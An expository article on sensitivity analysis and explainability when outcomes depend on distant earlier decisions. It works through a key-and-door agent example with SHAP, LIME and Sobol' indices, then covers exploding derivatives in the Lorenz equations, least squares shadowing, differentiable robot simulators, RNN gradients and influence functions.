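# Sensitivity analysis and local explanation when outcomes depend on distant past decisions

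## What local explanation measures, and why distant decisions escape it

Sensitivity analysis studies how the output of a model depends on its inputs. Hydrologists, engineers and economists use it to find out which uncertain quantities in a model matter, and the European Union requires it in policy assessment. Machine learning has similar tools, usually called explainable AI, which estimate how much each input feature contributed to a single prediction of a trained model. *Position Paper* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) argues that explaining a machine-learning model is a form of sensitivity analysis, and that machine-learning researchers have redeveloped parts of the older field without crediting it.

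Local sensitivity analysis measures how an output changes when one input changes slightly around a single point. Global sensitivity analysis measures how much of the output's variation each input accounts for over its whole range, including its interactions with other inputs. A local explanation accounts for one output in terms of the features of the input that produced it.

A local explanation is often what people want from a model that takes a loan application and returns a yes or a no. Systems that act over time, such as robots, reservoirs and software agents, are harder to explain because a result may depend on a choice made hundreds of steps earlier.

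### States, policies and late rewards

The vocabulary for such systems comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The state is everything a system carries from one step to the next that affects what happens later. For a car, this includes position, speed and remaining fuel. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that picks an action from the current state or history. A trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and observations in one complete run, and the return is the total reward collected over it: G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. Many textbooks also reduce each reward slightly for every step it is delayed. A delayed reward is one that arrives many steps after the decisions that led to it.

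A small example shows the difficulty. An agent walks through a building. Near the start, it can take a key (k = 1) or leave it (k = 0). A hundred steps later, it reaches a door and either tries to open it (d = 1) or walks past (d = 0). The door opens only with the key, and the agent gets a reward of 1 only if it opens the door, so the return is Y = k × d.

Researchers train real agents on fuller versions of this. In the Key-to-Door task of *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021), the agent has 15 steps to find a key in a small grid, then 90 steps to collect apples that give noisy rewards, then 15 steps in a room with a door worth 10 points. Similar tasks go back at least to *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018), and *Look Back* (2026) still uses a version. According to *Decision Transformer* (2021), these tasks are difficult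 because credit has to pass from the beginning of the episode to its end, skipping over the agent's actions in the middle.

### Tools that work around one point

*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) describes the partial derivative, a local measure, as the historical starting point of sensitivity analysis. It measures how fast the output changes when one input moves slightly away from a nominal setting, such as the mean of every input. If k and d could vary continuously from 0 to 1, the derivatives would be ∂Y/∂k = d and ∂Y/∂d = k, and both would be zero at (0,0).

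An agent either takes the key or doesn't, so the natural substitute for a small adjustment is to switch one choice at a time and hold the other fixed. At (0,0), the measured effect of each choice is also zero, because taking the key earns no reward if the agent then walks past the door, and trying the door without the key fails. Someone who had only this test would conclude that neither choice matters. At (1,1), switching either choice removes the whole reward, so each choice has an effect of 1 and the effects sum to 2, twice the reward to be explained.

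A saliency map is much the same idea drawn as a picture. For an image classifier, or an agent that plays a game from the screen, software computes how strongly each pixel affects the output and colours the picture accordingly. Some versions measure the effect by covering or blurring patches of the image instead of taking derivatives.

LIME (short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) replaces the derivative with a small regression. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. They depend a good deal on how much weight the distant copies get. Around (1,1), the coefficients are close to 1 for each choice when the far corner (0,0) gets almost no weight, and 1/2 when all four combinations get equal weight.

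Local explanations generally depend on the neighbourhood in this way. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show that eight popular methods, including LIME and plain gradients, all fit a linear model to the original model around the input, and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they score the fit. They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that however accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the worst error of the best simple model.

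SHAP, which also belongs to this family in its common KernelSHAP form, borrows from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a group among players who had earned them jointly. The Shapley value of a player is its average added contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate it with a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 49 each and a small one holds 2. No party has a majority alone and any two together do, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3. In symbols, if v(C) is what a coalition C achieves and there are n players,

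φᵢ = Σ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! × ( v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ),

where the sum runs over every coalition C that leaves out player i. Shapley proved that this is the only division in which the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares in a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the shares.

SHAP treats the features of an input as players in a game and the model's output as their winnings. To leave a feature out, the software averages the output over values from a reference distribution. If the reference is a fair coin flip for each choice, the expected return is 1/4 with neither choice known, 1/2 with only k = 1 or only d = 1 known, and 1 with both known. At the point (1,1), SHAP therefore assigns each choice ½(½ − ¼) + ½(1 − ½) = 0.375. The two values sum to 0.75, which is the actual return minus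 the average return.

| Choices (k, d) | Return | Change if k flips | Change if d flips | Shapley value of k | Shapley value of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | +1 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | +1 | 0 | −0.375 | +0.125 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 | +0.375 | +0.375 |

SHAP gives nonzero attributions at (0,0), where flipping either input alone changes nothing, because its reference distribution covers all four corners. This makes it less local than a derivative.

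For models that predict how a system will behave, a different kind of local test checks accuracy near one input. One-step accuracy is how well the model predicts the next output from the correct current input. A tester gives the model a recorded state, compares its prediction of the next state with the record, and then repeats the process from the next recorded state, so the model always starts from a correct state.

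### Measures over the whole range

Global methods try to cover the ground between the points. A cheap one is Morris screening, which Max Morris proposed in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*. It repeats the one-at-a-time test from many random starting points. From starting point x⁽ⁱ⁾, the elementary effect of input j is

Eⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ = ( f(x⁽ⁱ⁾ + Δeⱼ) − f(x⁽ⁱ⁾) ) / Δ,

where Δ is the size of the step and eⱼ indicates that only input j moves. After r repetitions the analyst computes the average size of the effect, μⱼ∗ = (1/r) Σ |Eⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾|, and its standard deviation σⱼ. A large μ∗ marks an influential input. A large σ means that the effect depends on the starting point, either because the response curves or because inputs interact. In the key-and-door example the elementary effect of the key is 0 whenever d = 0 and 1 whenever d = 1. With starting points spread evenly,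 μ∗ and σ are both 0.5, and a σ as large as μ∗ is the warning that the single-point tests could not give.

Iooss and Lemaître try the method on a simple flood model with eight inputs, such as the river's flow and the dyke's height. Forty-five runs are enough to show that three of the inputs have no influence. When the output is how far the water rises above the dyke, σ is very small compared with μ∗ and the model behaves almost linearly. When the output is cost, dyke height has a strong influence that is nonlinear or involves other inputs. A linear regression on cost gives dyke height an importance of 0.00, presumably because a higher dyke costs more to build but saves money on floods, and these opposing effects cancel out in a linear fit.

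Sobol' indices are more exact and more expensive. They rest on a decomposition of the output's variance into a part for each input alone, a part for each pair, and so on:

The variance of the outcome Y is the sum of a term for each input, a term for each pair of inputs, and higher-order terms: Var(Y) = Σ Dᵢ + Σ Dᵢⱼ + …, where Dᵢ = Var(E(Y | Xᵢ)) and Dᵢⱼ = Var(E(Y | Xᵢ, Xⱼ)) − Dᵢ − Dⱼ.

The first-order index Sᵢ = Dᵢ / Var(Y) is the share of the variance that input i accounts for by itself. The total index also includes the share from every interaction that involves i.

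If k and d are fair coin flips, the return is 1 a quarter of the time, so its variance is ¼ × ¾ = 3/16. Once k is known, the expected return is either 0 or 1/2, which has a variance of 1/16. The key and the door therefore each have a first-order index of 1/3. The remaining 1/16 of the variance, another third, comes from their interaction, so each total index is 2/3.

The total indices sum to 4/3 because, as *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) points out, they count an interaction once for every input in it, while first-order indices leave interactions out altogether. Shapley's rule offers a compromise here too. Applied to the variance, it yields "Shapley effects", which for independent inputs sum to one and lie between the first-order and total indices, according to *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026). For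 the key and the door they are 1/2 each. (The 0.375 from SHAP is a share of one trajectory's return, so there is no conflict.)

These results assume that the agent's choices are independent coin flips. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) notes that Sobol' indices need independent inputs and a single number as output, but a trained agent's choices are not independent. If the agent tries the door exactly when it holds the key, then k and d are the same variable, each first-order index is 1, and the "shares" of the variance add up to 2. SHAP has a related problem. Its usual reference draws the missing features independently, so it includes agents that try the door without a key, which this agent never does. A reference that preserves the link between the choices gives each one 0.25 at (1,1), compared with 0.375 under the coin flips. Beechey and colleagues discuss both conventions, and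 neither is simply right.

The other limit is computation. Iooss and Lemaître say that estimating one Sobol' index to within 10% can take up to 10,000 model runs. At that rate, estimating one index for each decision in a 120-decision trajectory would take over a million runs, and the indices wouldn't show which decisions interact.

### Asking why the agent opened the door

Suppose the agent has trained well. It took the key at step 5 and has just opened the door at step 105. A developer wants to know why it opened the door and applies a local explanation to that action.

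In the task from *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment*, the agent's network receives a picture of the current room and a channel called has_key, which is 1 if the agent has already collected the key. The policy depends only on these two inputs. Suppose that in the door room the agent opens the door if has_key is 1 and walks past if it is 0. Flipping has_key then changes the action. If has_key is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in the reference, SHAP gives it a value of 1 − ½ = 0.5 when the agent has the key, and gives every pixel a value of zero. The developer learns that the agent opened the door because it was holding the key.

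That is true, and it fully accounts for the action. But the decision at step 5 is not an argument of the function, so it cannot be assigned a derivative, a LIME coefficient or a Shapley value. The explanation would be the same whether the agent had crossed the room to fetch the key, stumbled over it, or started the episode with it. A good state holds everything from the past that still matters, so explaining an action by the state can show the effects of earlier decisions but not the decisions themselves.

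Beechey and colleagues make the point more broadly by separating an agent's behaviour from its outcomes. They give the example of a self-driving car that turns right at a junction because of a road sign, when the routes to the left and right are equally long. The sign explains the turn but does not affect the distance travelled. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three authors, showed that Shapley values computed on a policy describe how features contribute to the agent's decisions, not to its performance. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates the difference with two tasks, one in which an agent has to catch a ball and one in which an agent has to avoid it. The same movement earns a reward in one task and a penalty in the other, yet a method that looks only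 at the action returns the same explanation for both.

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classifies methods that look for the important steps of a trajectory separately from those that look for the important features of an observation. Most research has focused on other kinds of explanation than the important steps. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) counts 176 works that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain a single action and 13 that explain a sequence of interactions. He suspects that the field adopted its habits from work on explaining classifiers, where there is no sequence to explain.

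### Four separate causes

Local tests can fail on long trajectories for at least four different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The relevant decision may not be among the inputs examined. This is what happened at the door, and global analysis would not have helped. Sobol' indices for the policy at step 105, over every possible picture and both values of has_key, would still contain no entry for step 5. Nor is complexity to blame, since k × d is about as simple as a function can be. The analyst has to make the early decision an input, for instance by an intervention: go back to step 5, set k to 0 by hand, and let everything after it respond. The continuation that results is a rollout. (Comparing the agent's predicted return just before and just after step 5 is a cheaper substitute, if the predictions are any good.)

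Even when the early decision is included among the inputs, its derivative may be useless. The effect of an early state on a late one is the product of the one-step effects between them, and long products rarely stay near 1, even when every factor is close to 1. A hundred factors of 1.1 multiply to about 13,800, and a hundred factors of 0.9 to about 0.00003.

Interaction between decisions is a problem at any distance. The table above would look the same if the key and the door were one step apart. The problem gets worse over time because the later choice usually depends on the earlier one. At (0,0), flipping k while holding d at 0 doesn't change the reward. But if the agent's policy is to try the door whenever it has the key, setting k to 1 and letting the agent carry on produces a reward of 1. The direct effect of the key (its influence with the later steps held fixed) is 0, and its total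 effect (its influence by all routes) is 1. The total Sobol' index is a different quantity, despite its name. One-at-a-time tests measure the direct effect, but people who ask whether a decision mattered usually mean its total effect.

Small errors also accumulate, which is mainly a problem for models that stand in for the real system. A learned simulator of the building might carry the has_key flag correctly from one step to the next 99% of the time and never recover it once lost. Its one-step accuracy is 99%, because the tester supplies the correct flag at every step. In a rollout, each step starts from the model's own previous output, so the key survives a hundred steps only 37% of the time. Anyone who used the simulator to estimate the value of taking the key would get an answer far too low.

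### What local tests get right

A local test measures how a model behaves near a given input, which is often what people want to know. If a developer worries that the agent opens the door because of the wall's colour and not because it has the key, they can find out for that state by flipping has_key once and changing the wall colour once. A loan applicant can likewise use a local test to learn whether a slightly higher income would have changed the decision.

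Sometimes a local answer also holds further from the point where it was measured. If the model is linear, its derivative is the same everywhere. The overflow in the flood model is nearly linear, since a linear regression accounts for 98% of its variance, compared with 70% for the cost.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study explanations of models for tabular data. They count an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone left possible. A gradient is not informative if all we know about the model is that it is differentiable, because changing the function in a tiny region around the explained point can give it any gradient there without affecting its predictions on any finite set of other inputs. If the gradient is bounded and can change only at a limited rate,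 this is no longer possible, and the explanation becomes informative. Similarly, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees that may be arbitrarily deep, but informative if their depth is limited.

The assurance of smoothness or shallowness must come from outside the explanation. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying it alongside the explanation, for example by measuring how stable the model or the explanation is around the point in question.

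## Derivatives over long runs of the Lorenz equations and of simulated robots

Günther and colleagues want some guarantee of smoothness before anyone relies on a gradient. Systems that run for a long time make that guarantee hard to give, even when each single step is perfectly smooth. The standard example is a set of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. They describe, in very simplified form, a fluid between two horizontal plates, the lower one warmer than the upper:

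dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(r − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − bz

The state is the triple (x, y, z). The variable z tracks the flow of heat between the plates, and r, the Rayleigh number, is proportional to the difference in their temperatures. The other two constants are usually σ = 10 and b = 8/3. For r between about 25 and 90, the system is generally chaotic. The state circles one point for a while, crosses over to circle another, and never settles into a repeating pattern. Two runs that start from almost the same state soon diverge.

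Lea, Allen and Haine (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis of the climate of a chaotic system*, asked how the average of z over a run changes with r. They had climate models in mind, where the equivalent question might be how average temperature responds to carbon dioxide. One way to measure the change in z is to run the Lorenz equations at many values of r and plot the averages. For runs of 131.36 time units (about a hundred circuits), the plot is nearly a straight line with a slope of 0.96.

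This method needs at least one extra run for every parameter of interest, which takes too much computation for a model with thousands of them. The usual shortcut is the adjoint method, which applies the chain rule backwards through a single run to get the derivative with respect to every parameter at once. Backpropagation, which is used to train neural networks, is the same calculation. On the runs that gave a slope of 0.96, the adjoint method gave derivatives of around 10¹⁰⁰.

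### A long product of Jacobians

To see where such a number comes from, write one step of the simulation as sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, θ), where s is the state and θ a parameter. The Jacobian Jₜ = ∂sₜ₊₁/∂sₜ is the matrix of one-step derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which one component of the next state changes with one component of the current state. By the chain rule, the effect of the first state on the last is the product of all the Jacobians in between:

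∂s_T/∂s₀ = J_T₋₁ × J_T₋₂ × … × J₀.

A parameter acts at every step, so its derivative is a sum of such products:

ds_T/dθ = Σₖ (J_T₋₁ × … × Jₖ₊₁) ∂f(sₖ, θ)/∂θ.

Each term is the effect of a tiny push at step k on the end of the run. The terms for the earliest pushes are the longest products.

The Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which the product grows. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, define the largest one as

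λ = lim (1/T) log ‖J_T₋₁ × … × J₀‖ as T goes to infinity,

where the bars measure the most that a matrix can stretch a vector. A tiny disturbance grows roughly as e^(λT). If λ is negative, nearby runs converge. If it is positive they separate, and when the system also stays within bounds, that is the usual sign of chaos.

For r between 25 and 30, Lea and colleagues measured a growth rate of 0.933 per time unit. At a rate of about 0.9, a disturbance would grow by a factor of e⁴⁵, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹, over 50 time units. No real disturbance grows that much, because the state stays within a bounded region. A rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches a size of about 1 after 41 time units, after which the runs with and without the error follow different paths. A derivative, however, describes the effect of an infinitely small disturbance, whose growth the bounds never limit, so the derivative keeps growing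 throughout the run.

The figure of 10¹⁰⁰ applies at the upper end of the range of r. Near r = 94 the growth rate is 1.812, which gives growth by a factor of about 10¹⁰³ over 131.36 time units. A growth rate of 0.933 gives a factor of about 10⁵³, which is still too large to be useful. Below r = 20 the fluid settles into a steady state, the measured growth rate is practically zero (0.002), and the derivative remains usable.

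### How a derivative can be exact and useless

The derivative is correct for the run in question, and its size is not due to a programming error. Wang, Hu and Blonigan (2012), in *Least Squares Shadowing sensitivity analysis of chaotic limit cycle oscillations*, repeated the experiment and got the same astronomical values however they divided time into steps. But the derivative describes the curve over too small an interval to be useful.

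When Lea and colleagues plotted the average of z against r for runs of only 2.26 time units, the curve rose overall but had isolated spikes and dips. Raising r from 57 to 57.175 puts the run on a different path with a lower average. In longer runs these bumps shrink, roughly in proportion to 1/√T, and at 131.36 time units they are hard to see. But they also get closer together so quickly that their sides become steeper. For illustration, the function g(r) = r + 0.001 sin(10⁶r) stays within 0.001 of a straight line of slope 1, but its derivative ranges from −999 to 1,001.

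Wang and colleagues point out that a derivative of 10⁵⁰ can describe the curve only over intervals of less than about 10⁻⁵⁰. Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot even distinguish 1 from 1 + 10⁻¹⁶. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the average of the derivatives over a wider interval must still equal the curve's overall slope across it. But to produce that average, enormous positive and negative values must cancel almost perfectly, which won't happen with a practical number of samples.

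Over shorter runs, such as 0.1 time units, the derivative is well behaved but too small, because r has hardly had time to affect z. Lea and colleagues cite a 1986 adjoint analysis of a 10-day run of an atmospheric model, which put the warming from doubled carbon dioxide at 0.12 K. Models that include the ocean gave 1.5 to 4.5 K. The 10-day run missed most of this warming because sea temperatures take much longer to respond.

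An intermediate run length works, at least for the Lorenz equations. Lea and colleagues cut each long run into pieces about one circuit long, computed a derivative on every piece and averaged the results. The average came within about 10% of the true slope, for the same computing effort as the useless calculation. They doubted that the method would be reliable for more complex systems, and Wang and colleagues thought it took a lot of computation even for this one, because it needs so many trajectories.

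Lea and colleagues also suspected that the average over an infinitely long run might have no derivative for r between 25 and 50. David Ruelle had proved in 1997 that this average does have a derivative in a well-behaved class of chaotic systems. The adjoint method fails in these systems because it differentiates the average over a finite run and then lets the run grow longer, which doesn't give the same result as differentiating the infinite-run average.

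### Least squares shadowing

Wang and colleagues' method, least squares shadowing, tries to get the derivative of the long-run average by changing the problem that the computer differentiates. For an output J and a parameter s, it goes like this:

1. Simulate the system at the current value of s. This run is the reference trajectory, u_r(t).
2. Change s slightly, and drop the requirement that the new trajectory start where the old one did.
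3. Among all trajectories that obey the equations at the new s, find the one that stays closest to the reference from beginning to end. In symbols, minimise (1/T) ∫ ( ‖u(τ(t)) − u_r(t)‖² + α²(dτ/dt − 1)² ) dt, where τ is an adjustable clock and α sets how much the clock matters.
4. Differentiate that "shadow" trajectory with respect to s. If v is the resulting shift in the state and η the change in the speed of the clock, the derivative of the average is approximately (1/T) ∫ ( (∂J/∂u)v + ∂J/∂s + η(J − J̄) ) dt, where J̄ is the average of J over the run.

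In practice the computer skips the second trajectory and solves directly for v and η, which is a linear problem.

The clock is there because two runs can drift apart without chaos, just by getting out of phase. Karbasian and Vermeire (2026) show this in *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization of unsteady flapping wings* for the regular stream of eddies behind a cylinder. Changing the flow parameter alters the frequency of the eddies, so the ordinary sensitivity grows with time even though the flow is periodic.

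The system uᵢ₊₁ = 2uᵢ + s shows why dropping the fixed starting point helps. It stretches like a chaotic system but has no folding to keep it bounded. The derivative v of the state with respect to s obeys vᵢ₊₁ = 2vᵢ + 1. With a fixed starting point, v starts at 0 and grows through 1, 3, 7 and 15 to about 10¹⁵ after 50 steps. If v starts at −1 instead, it stays at −1. The least squares problem minimizes the overall size of v, so its solution stays close to −1 for all but the last few steps.

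The method assumes that the system is ergodic, which means that its long-run averages do not depend on where it starts, and uniformly hyperbolic. Uniform hyperbolicity means that, at every point the system visits, any small disturbance splits into a part that grows exponentially, a part that shrinks exponentially and a part that only moves the state forwards or backwards along its own path. The shadowing lemma then guarantees that a nearby trajectory exists however long the run. Under these assumptions, the computed derivative converges to the true one. *Convergence of the Least Squares Shadowing Method* (Wang, 2013) proved this for systems that move in discrete steps, and *Least Squares Shadowing Method for Sensitivity Analysis of Differential Equations* (Chater, Ni and colleagues, 2015) proved it for continuous time.

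Shadowing assumes that a system is uniformly hyperbolic. Wang acknowledges that most systems in science and engineering are not, and the Lorenz equations only come close. For r between 24.74 and 31, Wang and colleagues still got accurate and consistent derivatives from runs of just 50 time units, with a random error that shrank as 1/√T for runs of length T. Above r = 31 the equations depart further from the assumption, but shadowing was still more accurate than comparing pairs of ordinary runs of the same length.

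Since then, most of the work has aimed to reduce the computation and memory required. The original method solves for all the time steps in one system of equations, so the computer has to hold every Jacobian in memory at once. Later versions track only the directions in which disturbances grow. Thakur and Nadarajah (2025), in *A Stabilized March Approach to Adjoint-Based Sensitivity Analysis of Chaotic Flows*, replace the minimisation with well-chosen end conditions, so a computer can solve the problem in one backward sweep. They tested this on a version of the Lorenz equations with a known sensitivity of exactly 1, and their estimates converged to it. They also tried the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic equation in one space dimension with about 14 growing directions in their set-up. The sensitivity approached −1, the value that earlier shadowing studies had found, so this test mostly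 compares one shadowing method with another.

Karbasian and Vermeire cut the memory needed for shadowing from about 1.5 terabytes to about 4 megabytes by applying it to a small approximate model of the flow around a flapping wing. They used the resulting derivatives to reshape a two-dimensional wing section, raising its average thrust by 37% and its efficiency by 40%.

Thakur and Nadarajah describe two remaining difficulties. The amount of computation still increases with the number of directions in which small perturbations grow, and turbulent flows can have a great many. The shadow trajectory may also be unphysical. Even an ergodic system has some exceptional trajectories whose averages differ from the usual ones (a Lorenz run that starts exactly on a fixed point stays there), and the least squares problem does not exclude them.

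Another approach predicts a system's response to a push by applying formulas from statistical physics to its undisturbed fluctuations. The formulas need a smooth long-run distribution of states, which chaotic systems without noise often lack. Some versions add artificial noise to smooth the distribution, which Wang and colleagues consider a drawback. *Building causation links in stochastic nonlinear systems from data* (2025) treats added noise as less of a problem, on the grounds that physical systems and numerical simulations always contain a little noise.

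Shadowing computes the sensitivity of long-run averages, so neither it nor its faster versions can identify which decision caused a particular outcome. Chater and colleagues state that they are not trying to infer the state at any particular time. The method is stable because it lets the starting point move, but measuring the effect of an early decision requires keeping the start fixed and changing only that decision. In an ergodic system, moreover, a single early decision has no effect on the infinitely long average. The agent with the key is different because its episode ends at the door, and the outcome depends on whether it picked up the key a hundred steps earlier.

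### Simulated robots

Machine-learning researchers encountered the same problem when they began writing simulators that can be differentiated end to end. They hoped to train a robot's policy the way neural networks are trained, by following the derivative of the return.

In *PIPPS*, Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) studied a cart that must swing up a pole and balance it, a task of about 30 decisions. They moved the policy's parameters gradually in one direction and computed the gradient at each point from 1,000 simulated runs. The gradient was accurate at first, but further along its variance was about 400,000 times larger, so an accurate estimate would have needed some 400 million runs. Its direction was essentially random by then, and an optimiser that followed it would have moved at random too. Parmas and colleagues therefore don't regard gradient clipping, the common practice of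 scaling down any gradient that gets too large, as a real cure, because it shortens the step without correcting its direction.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, studied a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, whose policy picks its movements partly at random. With the randomness fixed, they plotted the robot's loss (a score that training tries to lower) as the policy's parameters changed. The curve was smooth for runs of a few steps and jagged for longer runs. Averaging over many random draws made it smooth again, but the variance of the gradient still grew exponentially with the length of the run, because each sampled gradient came from one of the jagged curves.

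They traced the growth to the Jacobians. With an ordinary random initial policy, many of the eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors whose direction it doesn't change) were larger than 1. When they multiplied the policy's initial weights by 0.01, the eigenvalues stayed close to 1 and the gradient no longer exploded.

If the average curve is smooth, it has a useful slope, and there is a way to estimate that slope without differentiating the simulator. Suppose we smooth a loss ℓ by adding random noise σε to the parameter, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution and σ now stands for the amount of noise. The smoothed loss is L(θ) = E[ℓ(θ + σε)], and its slope can be written in two ways:

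L′(θ) = E[ ℓ′(θ + σε) ] = E[ ℓ(θ + σε) × ε ] / σ.

The first expression averages derivatives. The second averages nudges to the parameters, each weighted by the resulting loss, so it treats the simulator as a black box. Both have the same expected value, but the variance of the first depends on how steep the loss is, while the variance of the second depends on how large it is. A chaotic simulator can make the loss extremely steep without making it large.

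Metz and colleagues illustrate this with ℓ(x) = 0.1 sin(wx/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1, a shallow bowl with ripples, and σ = 0.3. When w = 100, the smoothed curve has a slope of 0.1 at x = 5, while the ripples alone have slopes between −3.2 and 3.2. At w = 1,000, the ripples are ten times steeper but no taller. The first estimate therefore gets worse as w rises, while the second stays about the same.

Black-box estimates generally need more samples when there are more parameters, and they do badly when there is little noise, as the division by σ suggests. Parmas and colleagues compared both kinds, along with a hybrid that gives more weight at each step to whichever estimate varies less. They added the noise to the simulated motion rather than to the parameters, but the principle is the same. The table shows how often each method learned the task.

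| Task | Derivatives | Black-box estimate | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, standard noise | 74% | 96% | 99% |
| Cart and pole, very low noise | 69% | 57% | 82% |
| Balancing a unicycle | 80% | 47% | 94% |

So derivatives through a simulator can still carry information that black-box methods miss, provided something limits how far back they reach.

The Ant experiments gave similar results. Metz and colleagues tried to train a walking policy with gradients through all 400 steps of a run, but didn't get a useful policy even after an extensive search over settings. Clipping the gradients didn't help. They then truncated the gradient by cutting the chain of derivatives at regular intervals. Long segments still failed, and very short ones typically produced a robot that lunged a short distance to the right and stayed on its feet. Only a narrow range of lengths in between produced a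 robot that could walk. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that does not differentiate the simulator, did much better than all of these attempts.

Truncation deletes the longest products of Jacobians, which connect early actions to late rewards. An agent trained this way on the key-and-door task would get no credit for the key unless the segments were a hundred steps long. Metz and colleagues describe a common compromise, which is to differentiate through a handful of steps and then add a learned estimate of the remaining return. Any effects beyond those steps must then be captured by the estimate.

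In another of their examples, software packs discs of two sizes into a box, and the goal is to find how the result depends on the smaller diameter. Earlier researchers had differentiated through the whole packing process when the discs started close to a stable arrangement. When the discs start at random positions, small differences in those positions lead to quite different packings, and the variance of the gradient grows quickly. Derivatives taken through the training of a neural network can explode in the same way.

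### Gradients that vanish

Products of Jacobians can also shrink. This is a familiar problem in recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state forward. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the state as

xₜ = W tanh(xₜ₋₁) + W_in uₜ + b,

where u is the input and W, W_in and b are learned. Each Jacobian is W combined with the slopes of the tanh function, which never exceed 1. If W shortens every vector it multiplies, the product must shrink exponentially. The network then cannot learn connections between distant events, because the training signal from the later event has all but disappeared by the time it reaches the earlier one.

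Keeping W small prevents explosions but, as Pascanu and colleagues point out, it also makes the network forget its inputs exponentially fast. The better-known remedy is the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network from 1997 whose protected memory cells keep the Jacobians from shrinking so quickly. Mikhaeil and colleagues later proved that in every common type of recurrent network, including LSTMs, the Jacobian between distant states vanishes if the network settles into a stable fixed point or cycle, and explodes for almost every starting point if the network behaves chaotically. This is most troublesome for networks trained to imitate chaotic systems.

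An early state can still matter when the derivative of the outcome with respect to it vanishes. Pascanu and colleagues interpret a vanishing derivative roughly as a sign that the network is approaching a state it would have reached from any nearby early state. But if a system has several such resting states, the one it reaches depends on which neighbourhood it was in.

A single unit that follows xₜ₊₁ = tanh(2xₜ) climbs to about 0.96 and stays there if it starts at 0.1, and goes to −0.96 if it starts at −0.1. After 100 steps, the derivative of the final state with respect to the first is below 10⁻⁷⁰, even though the sign of the first state determines which value the unit settles at. The derivative explodes only if the unit starts at exactly 0, where it doubles at every step. A network could store whether an agent has picked up a key in the same way, and the more securely it stored this, the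 closer the derivative would be to zero. Flipping the stored value and running the network forward would still reveal the effect.

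## Tracing a trained network back to its training data

Training a neural network is a long process in which each step starts from the state left by the previous one. At each step, the computer measures the network's loss on a small batch of examples, and a rule called the optimizer adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce that loss. The state consists of the current parameters and any running averages the optimizer keeps from earlier steps. The behaviour someone wants to explain may appear only in the finished network.

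Suppose the network gives a strange answer and a developer suspects an example from early in training. A saliency map won't help, because the example isn't part of the input. The direct test is to train the network again without that example and see whether the answer changes. But each test requires a whole training run, and a large model has too many examples to try. Data attribution is the study of how to predict the results of retraining without doing it.

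### Influence functions

Let each training example i have a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 means normal use, and a weight of 0 leaves the example out. Training followed by a test is then a single function f(w), which turns a list of weights into, say, the finished network's loss on one question. An influence function is the derivative of f when every weight is 1. It predicts the effect of removing a set of examples S by extending a straight line:

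f(without S) ≈ f(with everything) − Σ ∂f/∂wᵢ, summed over the examples in S.

This is local sensitivity analysis with the training examples as the inputs. The idea comes from robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). The classic formula avoids differentiating through training by assuming that training ends at the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. In that case, with n examples,

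∂f/∂wᵢ = −(1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ),

where ∇L(test) and ∇L(zᵢ) are the gradients of the loss on the test question and on example i, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. All three use only the final parameters.

Fitting one number θ to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by least squares gives their mean, 4. The influence-function estimate of how much θ changes when the 10 is removed is (4 − 10)/5 = −1.2. The true change is −1.5, since the other four numbers average 2.5. With a thousand numbers, the estimate would be off by only 0.1%.

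Deep networks violate these assumptions. Their loss is not bowl-shaped, training usually stops before reaching a minimum, and H is so large that researchers have to approximate it. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Juhan Bae and colleagues concluded that, in neural networks, the usual approximations often estimate something other than the effect of retraining.

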